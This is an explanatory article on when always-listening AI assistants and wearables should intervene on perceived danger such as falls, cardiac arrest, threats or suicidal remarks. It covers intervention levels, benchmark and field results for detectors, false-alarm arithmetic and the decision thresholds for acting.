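# When an always-listening AI assistant should intervene on perceived danger

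## What always-listening assistants are and what they can do about danger

An always-listening assistant is an artificial intelligence (AI) assistant that processes sound continuously, not only after a command. Some also process video or body signals such as movement and pulse. They run on watches, phones, pendants and speakers, and companies sell most of them as conveniences that take notes, answer questions and remind people of what was said. But a microphone that is always on also picks up falls, smoke alarms, fights and talk of suicide, so designers must decide how the assistant should respond. It can stay silent, speak to the user, or tell someone else. An intervention is anything the assistant does unasked because it perceives danger, from a spoken remark to a call to the police.

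Any of these choices can turn out badly, because sound is poor evidence of danger. A dropped saucepan can make the same thud as a fall that breaks someone's hip, and a death threat can use the same words as a joke between friends.

### Wake words and continuous listening

Familiar voice assistants wait for a wake word, a fixed phrase such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". Their microphones are on the whole time, and the design blog Yanko Design is right that phones, earbuds and smart speakers are in that sense "always listening". A small program on the device compares each short stretch of sound with the pattern of the wake word and discards whatever doesn't match. If there is a match, the device passes the next words to a larger model that can work out what they mean. The small program can't tell a scream from a radio play, and it discards both because neither matches the wake word.

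A device that listens continuously runs some further test on everything it picks up. Engineers often run a small model first and a large one after it, because running a large model on a whole day of sound would use too much power. Siri Recap, a new Apple Watch feature that summarises the wearer's conversations, works this way. According to Six Colors' *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta* (2026), a lightweight model on the watch first checks whether the wearer is taking part in a conversation. If so, the watch encrypts the audio and sends it to the wearer's iPhone, which turns it into a shortened text. Apple's servers then filter out sensitive material and write the summary.

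A danger detector could work the same way, with a first test that takes little compute and picks out anything resembling a fall or a shout, and a more capable model that assesses what passes. But any sound the first test discards never reaches the model that might have recognized the danger. Siri Recap's first test checks for conversation, so a thud followed by silence would go no further than the watch.

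Live Rewind, which comes with the same software, captures sound continuously but transcribes it only on request. Privacy Guides' *New "Siri Recap" Feature for Apple Watches Can Create Summaries* (2026) describes a 15-second buffer that the watch constantly overwrites. When the wearer double-presses the crown, the watch displays the last 15 seconds of speech as text. Unless the wearer double-pressed the crown in time, the watch would overwrite a cry for help after 15 seconds without Live Rewind transcribing it.

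### The products of 2026

Apple presented Live Rewind and Siri Recap at a September 2026 launch (covered in Axios, *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage*, 2026), and a test version reached developers on 3 November. Live Rewind displays text and Siri Recap writes summaries, but neither does anything about danger. While Recap is on, the watch also listens to everyone else within earshot, as Whittaker points out in *Watch what you say* (2026).

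Recap would make a poor safety monitor even if Apple added an alarm to it. Apple lets the wearer restrict it by time and place, such as "never at night", and Recap pauses while the wearer takes a phone call or plays music through headphones. These limits are sensible for a note-taking tool, but they would prevent a safety monitor from detecting danger for hours. Apple also designs the summaries to leave out certain harmful content, including language that promotes self-harm, and the filter does not alert anyone to that language.

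The same watches do have one feature that responds to sounds of possible danger. Sound Recognition detects sirens, alarms and doorbells and notifies the wearer, even when the iPhone is elsewhere. Apple describes this as especially useful for people who are deaf or hard of hearing. The benefit is modest because when a smoke alarm sounds, another device has already detected the smoke, and the watch only relays the warning to someone who might not have heard it.

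Other functions on Apple's and Google's watches go further, though mostly without using sound. Apple Watches have had Fall Detection since 2018 and Crash Detection since 2022, and can call the emergency services on their own if the wearer does not respond. Watches detect falls mainly from movement: a sudden impact at the wrist, then stillness. Mehta and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Android could soon let you trigger Emergency SOS without touching your phone*, mention functions with the same names on Google's Pixel devices. They also found traces of an unreleased feature in the code of Google's Personal Safety app, including an animation suggesting that a user could start an emergency call, with location sharing and video recording, by saying "Help" three times. This would be closer to a wake word than to an intervention, because the user has to ask for it, and it would not help someone who had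 been knocked unconscious.

OpenAI is working on a device that may come closer to a general household listener. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*, relays a July 2026 Bloomberg report, based on people familiar with the project, that describes a portable speaker with a camera, other sensors, a battery and parts that move on their own. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot*, adds that OpenAI wants it to become more proactive over time, anticipating needs and offering information unasked. Horne's list of planned functions covers appliances, media, questions and messages, and does not mention emergencies. But if the speaker comments unprompted on its owner's emails, people may well expect it to notice when the owner falls in the same room.

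OpenAI reportedly planned to unveil the speaker in 2026 and sell it in 2027. News coverage through the end of November did not mention an unveiling. In the last days of November, reports on a trade-secrets dispute between OpenAI and Apple still described OpenAI's hardware as unreleased (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *OpenAI Countersues Apple*).

Home monitors for older people are the oldest products in this group, and the only ones whose main purpose is to get help. The basic version is a pendant with a button that connects the wearer to a staffed monitoring centre. Later versions add a motion sensor that raises the alarm after a fall, in case the wearer cannot press the button. Others replace the pendant with motion detectors, radar or cameras in the rooms, and react when someone falls or when nobody has moved for an unusually long time. An operator at the centre typically speaks to the person through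 a loudspeaker and then decides whether to phone a relative or an ambulance.

The functions that call for help today therefore rely mostly on movement or a button, while the new ones that follow conversation do not call anyone. An Apple Watch, for example, may call an ambulance after a hard fall, but Siri Recap on the same watch calls nobody, whatever it hears. There is so far little direct experience with assistants that combine the two by understanding what they hear and acting on it.

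### Five levels of intervention

Suppose a person who lives alone is in the kitchen, and an always-listening speaker in the next room picks up a heavy thud followed by silence. The assistant can intervene at five levels, each more disruptive than the last if nothing is wrong.

1. Stay silent. The assistant says nothing and tells nobody, though it can go on listening for a groan or for footsteps. If the noise was a saucepan, this is the ideal response. If the person is lying on the floor with a broken hip, they may lie there until somebody visits.
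2. Warn the user. The speaker announces that there was a loud noise in the kitchen. Here that is nearly useless, because the person was there. Warnings suit dangers that the user has not noticed, such as a smoke alarm at the other end of the house.
3. Ask the user. The speaker asks, "Are you all right?", and waits. A cheerful answer more or less settles the matter. No answer makes a fall more likely, but the person may also have gone out to the bins, or taken out a hearing aid.
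4. Tell a chosen contact or a monitoring centre. A daughter's phone rings, or an operator speaks through the loudspeaker. A human being now judges the situation, and may know that the user drops things often. The user has lost some privacy, and the daughter perhaps some sleep.
5. Call the emergency services or the police. An ambulance crew arrives and, if nobody opens, may force the door. This is the only level that brings trained help directly, and the only one that takes an ambulance away from other patients.

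Levels 4 and 5 are escalation, which means alerting someone other than the user. A check-in is a question or countdown that lets the user cancel before anyone else is alerted. An assistant can move from one level to another. For example, it can ask whether the user is all right, wait half a minute, call the user's daughter, and call an ambulance if she doesn't answer.

Much depends on what the assistant does when a check-in gets no reply. The code that Mehta and AssembleDebug found contains two prompts, one telling the user to say "yes" to continue and the other to say "cancel" to dismiss the call. If the call requires a "yes", an unconscious person gets no ambulance, and the two writers object to the design for roughly this reason. If the call goes ahead unless the user says "cancel", an unconscious person gets help, but the assistant also makes more needless calls, such as when the user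 has left the room. The second rule still fits better in the kitchen, where silence is half of the evidence.

### Four outcomes, and how to count them

There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether there is danger and whether the assistant intervenes. A true alarm is an intervention when the danger is real, such as when a person has fallen. A false alarm is an intervention when there is no danger. A miss is a real danger in which the assistant intervenes too late or not at all. Correct silence is when there is no danger and the assistant does not intervene, which is the case almost all the time in almost every home.

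The level of intervention complicates this scheme a little. An assistant that only remarks on the noise to an unconscious person has technically intervened, but the person is no better off than if it had stayed silent. If help comes too late, it makes sense to count that as a miss.

Researchers and manufacturers describe a detector's performance with a few standard measures. Sensitivity is the share of real dangers that the system detects. The false-alarm rate is how often it alarms when nothing is wrong. This figure means little without its unit, which may be per sound clip, per hour or per user-year (one person monitored for one year). The base rate is how often the danger occurs among the people or hours monitored. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are true. This matters most to a daughter woken by a fall alarm, because it is the chance that her parent has fallen.

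Positive predictive value depends heavily on the base rate. In a hypothetical group of 100 frail people living alone, each person has one fall a year after which they cannot get up, and 100 harmless thuds from pans, doors and dropped books. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% picks up 90 of the 100 falls. If it also alarms at 5% of the 10,000 harmless thuds, it raises 500 false alarms. Of its 590 alarms, 90 are true, a positive predictive value of about 15%.

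If the same detector were installed in the homes of 100 younger people, who make just as much noise but have only ten such falls a year between them, it would detect nine of the falls and again raise 500 false alarms. Fewer than 2% of its alarms would be true. Its sensitivity and false-alarm rate are the same in both groups, so a buyer in either group who knew only those two figures couldn't tell how far to trust an alarm.

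The example also shows why the unit matters, since a false-alarm rate of only 5% per thud comes to five false alarms per user-year. A detector with that rate can be good enough for one level of intervention and unfit for another. Most people would put up with being asked needlessly five times a year whether they are all right, but if the assistant called an ambulance every time, crews would make 500 needless trips a year to the same 100 homes.

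### A threat in a quarrel and a remark about suicide

The kitchen case is in some ways easy, because only the user is at risk and the assistant can try to ask them. Two other cases are harder. In one, the assistant hears one member of a quarrelling couple shout, "I'll kill you." In the other, a user alone late at night says that everyone would be better off without them.

In a quarrel, the user may be in danger or may be the one making the threat, or there may be no danger. If the threat is serious, help may have only minutes to arrive, whereas someone with a broken hip may survive for hours on the floor. It is also risky for the assistant to ask "Are you safe?" aloud, because the attacker would hear it, learn that something is listening, and perhaps know who turned it on.

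In the case of the remark about suicide, the person in danger is again the user, who is awake and able to talk, so the assistant can keep asking questions. It is much less clear how soon the user needs help. They may be in danger within the hour, may have felt this way for months, or may just be tired and speaking loosely. They may also refuse outside help, and unlike the person on the kitchen floor, they may have kept quiet about their state because they did not want anyone told.

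Both cases depend on understanding language, so detecting sounds such as thuds is not enough. The assistant has to know who spoke, to whom, and in what tone. Siri Recap handles this kind of speech, but Apple designed it not to attribute words to speakers and to remove content that suggests tone before the text leaves the phone. This protects the people in the room, but it also removes much of what anyone would need to tell a threat from a joke.

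## How well current systems detect danger

An assistant can only tell a threat from a joke if its model can interpret the whole scene. General multimodal models come closest to this. They process images, video or sound as well as text, and can in principle recognize any danger that a person could describe to them. Other detectors look for a single event, such as a fall or a stopped pulse. In published tests, these detectors raise far fewer false alarms than general models, but many of their best results come from volunteers simulating emergencies.

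### General models as safety monitors

*PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 general models could watch a video and warn of an accident before it happened. In an earlier benchmark, PaSBench (2025), which used series of still images, models missed 45–55% of the risks. Still images can't show whether a warning comes at the right moment, and PaSBench had no safe scenes for counting false alarms.

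PaSBench-Video has 481 clips that lead to an accident and 259 in which nothing dangerous happens. Of the risky clips, 201 come from dashcams, 201 come from home cameras, surveillance cameras and videos of everyday mishaps, 46 show industrial sites, and 33 show care settings. For each risky clip, annotators marked the first frame that would justify a warning and the frame in which the accident begins. The median gap between the two is three seconds. In one clip, an infant starts to climb the rail of a crib and goes over it about eight seconds later. In a dashcam clip, a vehicle ahead brakes and a collision with a cyclist follows 1.5 seconds later.

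The models received each clip as a stream, with no access to later frames. Every 0.3 seconds, a model got the latest three seconds of video and its own short summary of the scene so far, and had to decide whether to warn now and about what. Zhao and colleagues instructed the models to warn only of a concrete, visible risk and to stay silent about normal traffic or people who were merely nearby.

To count as well timed, a warning had to come no earlier than the first visible sign of danger and no later than one second before the accident. There were four measures, each stricter than the one before:

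- Any-Det counts a clip if the model gave any warning up to one second before the accident, however early.
- Any-Hit requires at least one well-timed warning, whatever came before it.
- First-Hit requires the model's first warning to be well timed.
- First-Act requires a well-timed first warning that also names the right source of danger.

First-Hit and First-Act are the most informative measures for a home assistant, because a user who has just heard three false alarms may ignore a valid warning. For the safe clips, Zhao and colleagues reported the share in which a model gave at least one warning.

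Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score on First-Act, at 20.0%. It gave some warning in 93.6% of the risky clips, but its first warning was well timed in only 30.8%. It raised a false alarm in about 83% of the safe clips. Claude Opus 4.7 gave some warning in 80.2% of the risky clips, a well-timed first warning in 28.1%, and a correctly explained one in 14.3%. It raised a false alarm in 46.7% of the safe clips. These scores are from spring 2026, and developers have released newer models since.

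Models that did better on First-Act also tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of 0.64 across the 13 models (1 would be a perfect straight line). Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models differ mainly in how readily they warn, and hardly at all in how well they recognize danger. That is probably too strong, because a correlation of this size leaves a lot of room for exceptions. For example, Opus 4.7 raised false alarms in 22.7% of the safe home and surveillance clips, compared with about 59% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Opus also had the better-timed first warnings in everyday scenes, which a difference in readiness to warn would not produce.

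The kind of scene made a large difference. On home and surveillance cameras, Opus 4.7 gave a well-timed first warning in 56.2% of risky clips and a false alarm in 22.7% of safe ones. On dashcam footage from one collection, the figures were 6.2% and 81.9%. These figures cover only the subsets for which the benchmark has matching safe clips. The model's First-Hit score was 41.3% over all everyday clips and 12.4% over all driving clips. Zhao and colleagues suggest that danger at home usually looks odd, like open flames or a stranger at the door at 2:30 a.m., whereas a road looks much the same a few seconds before a crash as at any other time. To predict a crash, a model would have to work out where each vehicle is heading.

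A household assistant would work in the easier of these settings, but a false alarm rate of 22.7% per clip is still high. Opus 4.7 raised false alarms in 35 of the safe home and surveillance clips, which total about two hours of video, so it raised at least 17 an hour. The rate over a whole day would be lower in a real home, because people are out or asleep for much of the day. Even at a hundredth of that hourly rate, the assistant would interrupt a household for no reason about four times a day.

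### Why more sensitive models warned too early

In PaSBench-Video, models that warned more often missed fewer dangers, but they mostly replaced those misses with premature warnings. The share of clips with a well-timed first warning stayed between 9% and 31% for all 13 models, however often they warned.

The likely reason is that the models respond to how busy a scene is. Suppose a model scores how alarming each moment looks and warns when the score passes a threshold. If the score rose only when danger appeared, lowering the threshold would turn misses into timely warnings. But if the score follows the amount of activity, a busy junction passes the lower threshold in the first second of the clip, long before anything goes wrong, and the clip counts as a failure because the first warning came too early. This fits the driving results, where 90% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's first warnings and 72% of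 Opus 4.7's came before the first visible sign of danger. On safe driving clips, which lasted 36 seconds on average, Opus 4.7 averaged 38.9 warnings per clip, or about one in every three times it had to answer.

The scoring rule accounts for some of the premature warnings. When annotators were unsure where the danger first became visible, they chose the later frame, so a model that detected the danger slightly before that frame would lose the point. But this can't explain the false alarms on safe clips.

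On average, only 57% of well-timed first warnings identified the right danger. Among 504 that did not, the most common error (36.9%) was picking the wrong object of the right type, such as a bus in the next lane when a car was pulling out of a parking spot. In another 33.9%, the model picked the wrong type, such as a pedestrian when the danger was a car. Misidentifying the danger may do little harm if the assistant only has to make someone look up, but it does more harm if the assistant has to tell an ambulance service what has happened.

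The benchmark tests only vision, which limits what it shows about a listening assistant, and Zhao and colleagues removed clips in which the warning sign was a sound. A video generator made all 79 care and industrial clips from written scenarios and safety animations. The benchmark includes no safe scenes in either setting, so it can't measure how often the models would raise false alarms in a care home. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of two models used to screen the candidate clips for predictable accidents, which may have raised its score slightly.

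### Speed and cost

The tests in effect paused each video until the model answered, but events in front of a real camera would continue. In measurements on 20 May 2026, the fastest model, GPT-5.4 mini, took a median of 3.5 seconds per answer, over ten times the 0.3-second interval between questions. Two small open-weight models, running on one high-end graphics processor, took more than 100 seconds. Half of the first warnings that came between the first visible sign of danger and the accident left 1.7 seconds or less, so a further delay of 3.5 seconds would have made most of them useless.

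Delay matters less after the harm is done. If a person is already lying on the kitchen floor, taking four seconds to recognize it makes little difference. But the cost of monitoring matters in either case. Zhao and colleagues estimated that monitoring continuously with one camera would cost up to $12,000 a day with Opus 4.7, over $2,000 with other top models, and $49–109 with open-weight models. These figures assume one call every three seconds, and the cost would be ten times higher at the interval they tested. Even $49 a day comes to almost $18,000 a year, far more than most households would pay.

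A two-stage design like Siri Recap's would reduce running costs. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) built ProAgent, an assistant with a similar design, which they describe in *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention*. A small timing model processes the scene every 200 milliseconds and outputs either silence or response. A larger model composes the remark or action only when the timing model triggers it. Yang and colleagues trained the timing model on 224,268 sequences from about 20,000 videos, including stretches in which the right output was silence throughout.

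An October 2026 test compared ProAgent with newer general models, including GPT-6, but it measured general helpfulness, not danger detection. A typical task is to speak up when a pot is about to boil over. The main score, F1, combines the share of useful moments at which the system spoke with the share of its remarks that came at a useful moment. When the systems knew what kind of help the user wanted, ProAgent scored 42.43% and made 0.04 badly timed remarks a minute, while GPT-6 scored 32.44% and made 2.49 a minute.

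A household assistant would usually have only a general role, with no list of what to look out for. Given such a role, GPT-6 scored 25.66% and made 1.32 ill-timed remarks a minute, or about 79 an hour. ProAgent made 0.18 a minute, or about 11 an hour, and its F1 score was only 1.47 points above that of the next best system. Training on when to keep quiet evidently helps a lot, but it isn't enough by itself. Another system in the test, Dispider, made even fewer ill-timed remarks, but its F1 score was 1.09% because it almost never spoke at a useful moment. These results don't show how a late-2026 model would do on PaSBench-Video, but they do show that GPT-6 still interrupts at the wrong times.

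### Detecting a stopped heart

Detecting a single kind of event is easier. The Loss of Pulse Detection feature on Google's Pixel Watch 3 looks for cardiac arrest in people who are alone. *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3* (Shah and Sunshine, 2025) gives survival rates in the Seattle area of 20% for witnessed arrests and 4% for unwitnessed ones.

The watch detects a lost pulse by shining light into the skin and measuring how much comes back, which varies with each heartbeat. It runs three tests in a row before raising an alarm. First, the strength of the pulse signal must drop suddenly while the arm is still. Next, a machine-learning model must calculate that the pulse has probably stopped. Finally, the watch turns on more lights and light sensors to check for a weak pulse it might have missed. If all three tests indicate a lost pulse, the watch prompts the wearer, and it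 tries to call the emergency services if there is no response for 35 seconds. The first test uses sensors already running for heart rate and step counts, so the feature uses little battery, and all the processing takes place on the watch.

A cardiac arrest detector is hard to test because arrests are so rare. Shah and Sunshine estimate that recording a few hundred as they occur would take millions of person-years. The researchers first put watches on patients whose doctors were briefly stopping their hearts to test an implanted defibrillator. The signal at the wrist looked much like the signal from an arm with a tourniquet, so the researchers could then use tourniquets on volunteers to simulate arrests. *Automated loss of pulse detection on a commercial smartwatch* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reported that the watch detected 67.23% of simulated arrests. In daily use, it made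 one unintended emergency call per 21.67 user-years.

That rate is low mostly because of the check-in. In *Effect of a grace period on false alarm rates*, Hup, Bouchnaf and colleagues (2026) report that the detector alone raised 1.43 false alarms per user-year, so wearers must have cancelled about 30 out of every 31. They also calculated rates for two more sensitive detectors, one that detected 90.3% of arrests with 511 false alarms per user-year and another that detected 98% with 526. The tests used different methods, so the comparison is rough, but Google seems to have accepted missing a third of arrests to keep false alarms rare.

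Simulated arrests may also be easier to detect than many real ones. In *Automated cardiac arrest detection using wrist-derived photoplethysmography during withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment*, Edgar, Jansen and colleagues (2026) put a different wristband on intensive-care patients who were about to die after doctors withdrew life support. They adjusted the algorithm on 21 patients and tested it on another 23, where it detected all 23 arrests and gave one false alert in 172.5 hours. These patients' circulation failed gradually, and their hearts were in rhythms that a defibrillator cannot correct. Edgar and colleagues say such rhythms account for 60–80% of arrests outside hospital. Google's first test looks for a sudden drop, so nobody knows whether its 67% would hold when circulation fails gradually.

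The perfect score came from 23 patients, so the true sensitivity could be as low as 82%. The patients were sedated and did not move, and movement is the main thing that disturbs the signal. The researchers ran the algorithm on recordings afterwards, not live. They cite European resuscitation guidelines from 2025, which recommend wearable detectors of cardiac arrest only within formal research programmes.

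Evidence from real cardiac arrests in daily life is so far limited to individual cases. *Out-of-hospital cardiac arrest detection by a wearable* describes a patient whose heart stopped while cycling alone. Researchers later analysed the wristband data and found that the pulse disappeared 8–10 seconds before the fall. *Wearable saving lives*, by Jansen, Jaspers Focks and colleagues, describes a patient whose smartwatch had no arrest detector but recognized the collapse as a fall and alerted emergency contacts and the ambulance service. The patient recovered fully. A detector for one event can therefore sometimes catch another if both make a person fall.

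### Falls in the laboratory and at home

Fall detectors do very well in laboratories. *A Comparative Overview of Technological Advances in Fall Detection Systems* lists sensitivities from 87% to 100%, nearly all from controlled or simulated tests. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Fall detection and pre-impact prediction technologies in older adults*, reviewed 243 studies and found that more than half relied mainly on simulated falls, often by young and healthy volunteers. Only 21 included some real-world testing with people aged 65 or over. Performance tends to drop outside the laboratory. Yasmin, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices*, note that watches and phones have particular trouble detecting soft falls.

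*Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection* (Kamo, Oyama and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of ceiling-mounted depth cameras in the rooms of seven residents of a Japanese care home for people with Parkinson's disease and related disorders. The software reduced each person to a moving skeleton of 18 points and raised an alert when the skeleton appeared to fall. Two researchers watched all 6,272 hours of video and counted 74 real falls, of which the system had detected 39 (52.7%). After four residents, the makers fixed some faults, and the system then detected 23 of 34 falls (67.6%) among the remaining residents. Fewer than half of its alerts were for real falls, both overall (45.3%) and after the update (41.8%).

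The system missed almost half of the falls, a poor result compared with the laboratory figures, but it still detected nearly twice as many as the home's staff had recorded (28.4%). The sample is small. All 74 falls came from six people, so one person with an unusual way of falling could shift the result. These residents also fell about once every three and a half days, far more often than in most homes, so a smaller share of alerts would be true elsewhere.

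Phones have done somewhat better. *A smartphone-based online system for fall detection with alert notifications* describes a field test in which 23 people with a high risk of falling carried a phone for a total of 2,070 days. The system detected 27 of 37 falls and raised one false alarm every 46 days. Only 37.5% of its alarms were true, but 42.2% of the false ones were stumbles, which a relative might well want to know about.

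A detector with high specificity (the share of harmless moments in which it correctly raises no alarm) can still raise many false alarms. *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis* discusses a wearable system with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 98%. The system raised 0.65 false alarms a day, because all but 270 of the more than two million seconds recorded were ordinary life.

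The following table converts the rates to false alarms per user-year.

| Detector | Source | Setting | Sensitivity | False alarms per user-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-pulse watch, after the check-in | Shah and colleagues | Simulated arrests; daily wear for false alarms | 67% | 0.05 |
| Same watch, before the check-in | Hup and colleagues | Same | 67% | 1.4 |
| Fall detection by phone | *A smartphone-based online system for fall detection with alert notifications* | Daily life | 73% | 8 |
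| Cardiac-arrest wristband | Edgar and colleagues | Sedated patients | 100% | 51 |
| Ceiling camera for falls | Kamo and colleagues | Care home | 53% | 66 |
| Wearable fall detector | *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis* | Homes | 92% | 237 |

The sensitivities in the table differ by less than a factor of two, but the false-alarm rates differ by a factor of several thousand. Wheelchair users would fare worse than the table suggests. *Development and Validation of a Fall Detection System for Older Adults* (Rice, Peeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that current detectors do not accurately recognize falls from wheelchairs. It also reports that people spend an average of nine minutes on the floor after these falls and that 80% need help to recover.

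Accurate detection doesn't guarantee a better outcome. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults* reviewed trials in hospitals and care homes and found no convincing evidence that detection systems reduce falls or injuries. This counts less against detectors meant to bring help after a fall, since they act too late to prevent one.

### Listening for a single sound

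In *Contactless cardiac arrest detection using smart devices*, Chan, Rea and colleagues (2019) tried to make smart speakers recognize, by sound alone, agonal breathing, the irregular gasps that about half of people in cardiac arrest make. They took 236 gasps from recordings of emergency calls in the Seattle area, where operators had often asked the caller to hold the phone to the patient's mouth. They replayed these at various distances and with background noise to make over 7,000 training examples. They used snoring and other sounds from a sleep laboratory for contrast.

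Chan and colleagues' classifier recognized 97.24% of agonal gasps and wrongly flagged 0.49% of other clips. In recordings that 35 people made in their own bedrooms, it flagged 0.22% of the 2.5-second segments, or 515 false detections in 164 hours, about three an hour. Agonal gasps come every 10–20 seconds, so the researchers tried requiring a second gasp after such an interval, which cut the false detections to about three in total. Requiring a third gasp as well eliminated them but delays detection by up to 40 seconds.

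When the phone was playing a podcast or white noise, accuracy fell to 22% at low volume and 5% at high volume. Subtracting the phone's own sound from the microphone recording brought accuracy back to over 98%. Any smart speaker that plays music would need the same correction.

Chan and colleagues' classifier detects cardiac arrest from the sound of gasping. It ran quickly, taking 21 milliseconds per audio segment on a phone and 58 on a smart speaker. But it could not detect cardiac arrest in the half of patients who do not gasp. The researchers designed it only for bedrooms and never tested it on an arrest as it happened.

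More recent work on traffic shows how much a sound detector depends on its surroundings. *Evidence of Absence* (Xu and Sankar, 2026) describes a system that uses a microphone array and a camera to detect vehicles approaching a blind junction. If the microphones pick up an engine and the camera shows no car, the best explanation is a car behind the corner. On real recordings, the system gave its warning an average of 1.7 seconds before the vehicle came into view. It detected as many vehicles as an earlier acoustic method, with 42% fewer false alarms. However, the part that recognizes vehicle sounds worked less well at a junction that was new to the system, and noise from the moving car that carried the microphones remained the biggest obstacle.

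The same reasoning could apply to the thud in the kitchen, where the absence of footsteps suggests a fall. But kitchens vary at least as much as junctions do, with different echoes and appliances, so a detector that works in one home may need adjusting in another.

### What the signal leaves out

Several of these tests were possible only because the detector responds to an imitation as it would to a real emergency. A tourniquet can simulate a stopped heart because a watch's sensors record almost the same signal in both cases. Chan and colleagues played gasps through a loudspeaker and counted it as a success when an Amazon Echo recognized them. The Echo would presumably also respond to realistic gasping on television.

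PaSBench-Video excludes ambiguous scenes. Zhao and colleagues removed deliberate stunts and staged crashes from the risky clips, and anything with even a slight hint of danger from the safe ones. The false-alarm rates therefore come from scenes that did not resemble emergencies, and would probably have been higher if the safe clips had included horror films and pillow fights.

A better model would help only if real and pretended danger differ in the signal. Suppose an assistant hears 50 playful or acted screams for every scream of real distress, and they all sound alike. A detector that responds to the real one will respond to the others too, so only one in 51 of its alarms will be for real distress. Xu and Sankar prove a related result for their junctions, that no method using only sound can recover information that only the camera captures.

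Other evidence helps an assistant more in some cases than in others. A film is the easiest to recognize, because the voices come from the position of the television, there may be music under the dialogue, and the assistant may have started the film itself. When a friend says "I'll kill you" as a joke, the tone of the reply often shows that it is one, and so does a history of similar jokes, if the assistant keeps one. A rehearsal is harder to recognize, because good actors try to make the scene sound real. The best clue may be a remark several minutes earlier about starting the scene again, which a detector that works on clips of two or three seconds would no longer have.

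Consensual rough play, whether wrestling or sex, is probably the hardest case. The people involved may have agreed to it days earlier and in another place. Cries of pain and even the word "stop" can be part of what they agreed to, but one of them can also withdraw consent partway through by saying the same word in much the same voice.

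## How to set the threshold

When a scream from a film sounds like a scream from a victim, an assistant can only estimate the probability of danger and decide whether it is high enough to act on. The threshold is the probability above which the assistant intervenes at a given level. A threshold of 50% is right only if a needless intervention does exactly as much harm as a missed danger.

### The basic rule

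Let p be the probability that the danger is real, B the harm that the intervention averts if it is, and C the cost of intervening if it isn't. If the assistant stays silent, there is a chance p that someone suffers the harm B, so the expected loss is pB. If it intervenes, there is a chance 1 − p that it does so for nothing, and the expected loss is (1 − p)C. Intervening is better when

pB > (1 − p)C

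Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, so the assistant should intervene when

p > C / (B + C)

B includes only the harm that the intervention would prevent. In a medical example from *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, the harm is 95 points for an undetected disease, 15 for a detected and treated one, and 5 for a needless intervention. B is therefore 80 and C is 5, so the threshold is 5/85, or 5.9%. A doctor who follows the rule will intervene at that risk even though 16 out of 17 such patients are healthy.

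The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to C. Whoever sets it must be able to say how many needless interventions they would accept to avert the harm from one broken hip, for example, but they don't have to put a price on the injury.

Pauker and Kassirer described this kind of threshold for medical treatment in 1975. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied the same reasoning to software that acts unasked. Horvitz's test system, LookOut, read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

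Horvitz assigned a utility to each of four outcomes: acting or not acting, when the user did or did not want the service. B is then the gain from acting when the user wants it, and C is the loss from acting when the user doesn't. Both change with the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone who is concentrating, which raises C and the threshold. A missed chance to help matters more when the user is in a hurry, which raises B and lowers the threshold. In a home, speaking aloud is more disruptive at three in the morning than at noon, and help after a fall is worth more to someone who lives alone.

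### A threshold for each level of intervention

Asking a question and calling an ambulance differ in both B and C, so they need different thresholds. The table gives invented values for the thud in the kitchen, on a scale where the harm of one needless question is 1.

| Level | B | C | Better than silence above | Best level when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | 300 | 1 | 0.3% | 0.3–6% |
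| Tell a chosen contact | 600 | 20 | 3.2% | 6–47% |
| Call an ambulance | 800 | 200 | 20% | Above 47% |

The last two columns differ because the assistant has to compare each level with the next one down as well as with silence. At a probability of 25%, calling an ambulance is better than doing nothing, but phoning the user's daughter is better than either, because she can call the ambulance herself if her parent needs one. Compared with phoning her, going straight to the ambulance prevents 200 more units of harm in a real fall but causes 180 more in a false alarm. Applying the same formula to these differences gives a threshold of 180/380, or 47%.

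Horvitz compared three options: acting, asking the user first, and doing nothing. Asking is usually less useful than acting when the user wants the service, but less annoying when the user doesn't, so it is the best choice when the probability that the user wants the service is intermediate.

*RESCUE* (October 2026) tested monitors that raise an alarm when a robot controlled by an AI model seems about to fail. With the same monitors, replacing an immediate stop and reset with a scripted recovery cut the excess cost of the alarms by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4. But in the two main conditions, which used robots with strong control models, no monitor demonstrably cost less than never intervening, even with scripted recovery and thresholds chosen to minimise cost. Some detectors may therefore have no useful threshold. Before selling an assistant, a manufacturer should compare it with one that always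 stays silent.

### Rare dangers and frequent decisions

An assistant that listens all day makes a very large number of decisions. Suppose it decides once a minute whether the user has had a dangerous fall, with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per decision, and the user has one such fall a year. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the assistant raises about 526 false alarms and 0.95 true ones. Its positive predictive value is 0.18%, so about one alarm in 554 is real.

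The alarm is strong evidence of a fall, since it is 950 times as likely in a minute with a fall as in a minute without one. But before the alarm, the odds of a fall in any given minute are only one to 525,599. With the figures in the table, an alarm from this detector would not justify even asking a question. An alarm would justify calling an ambulance only if the assistant raised no more than about one false alarm a year, which would require a false-alarm rate 500 times lower.

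Suppose a much better detector makes one false emergency call per 20 user-years, and the danger affects one user in 1,000 each year. Among 1,000 users, the detector would make 50 false calls a year and at most one true call, so at most 2% of its calls would be true. Google's loss-of-pulse watch has a similar rate of false calls, and Shah and colleagues measured its sensitivity at 67%. At that sensitivity, only 1.3% of calls would be true, or about 75 false calls for each true one.

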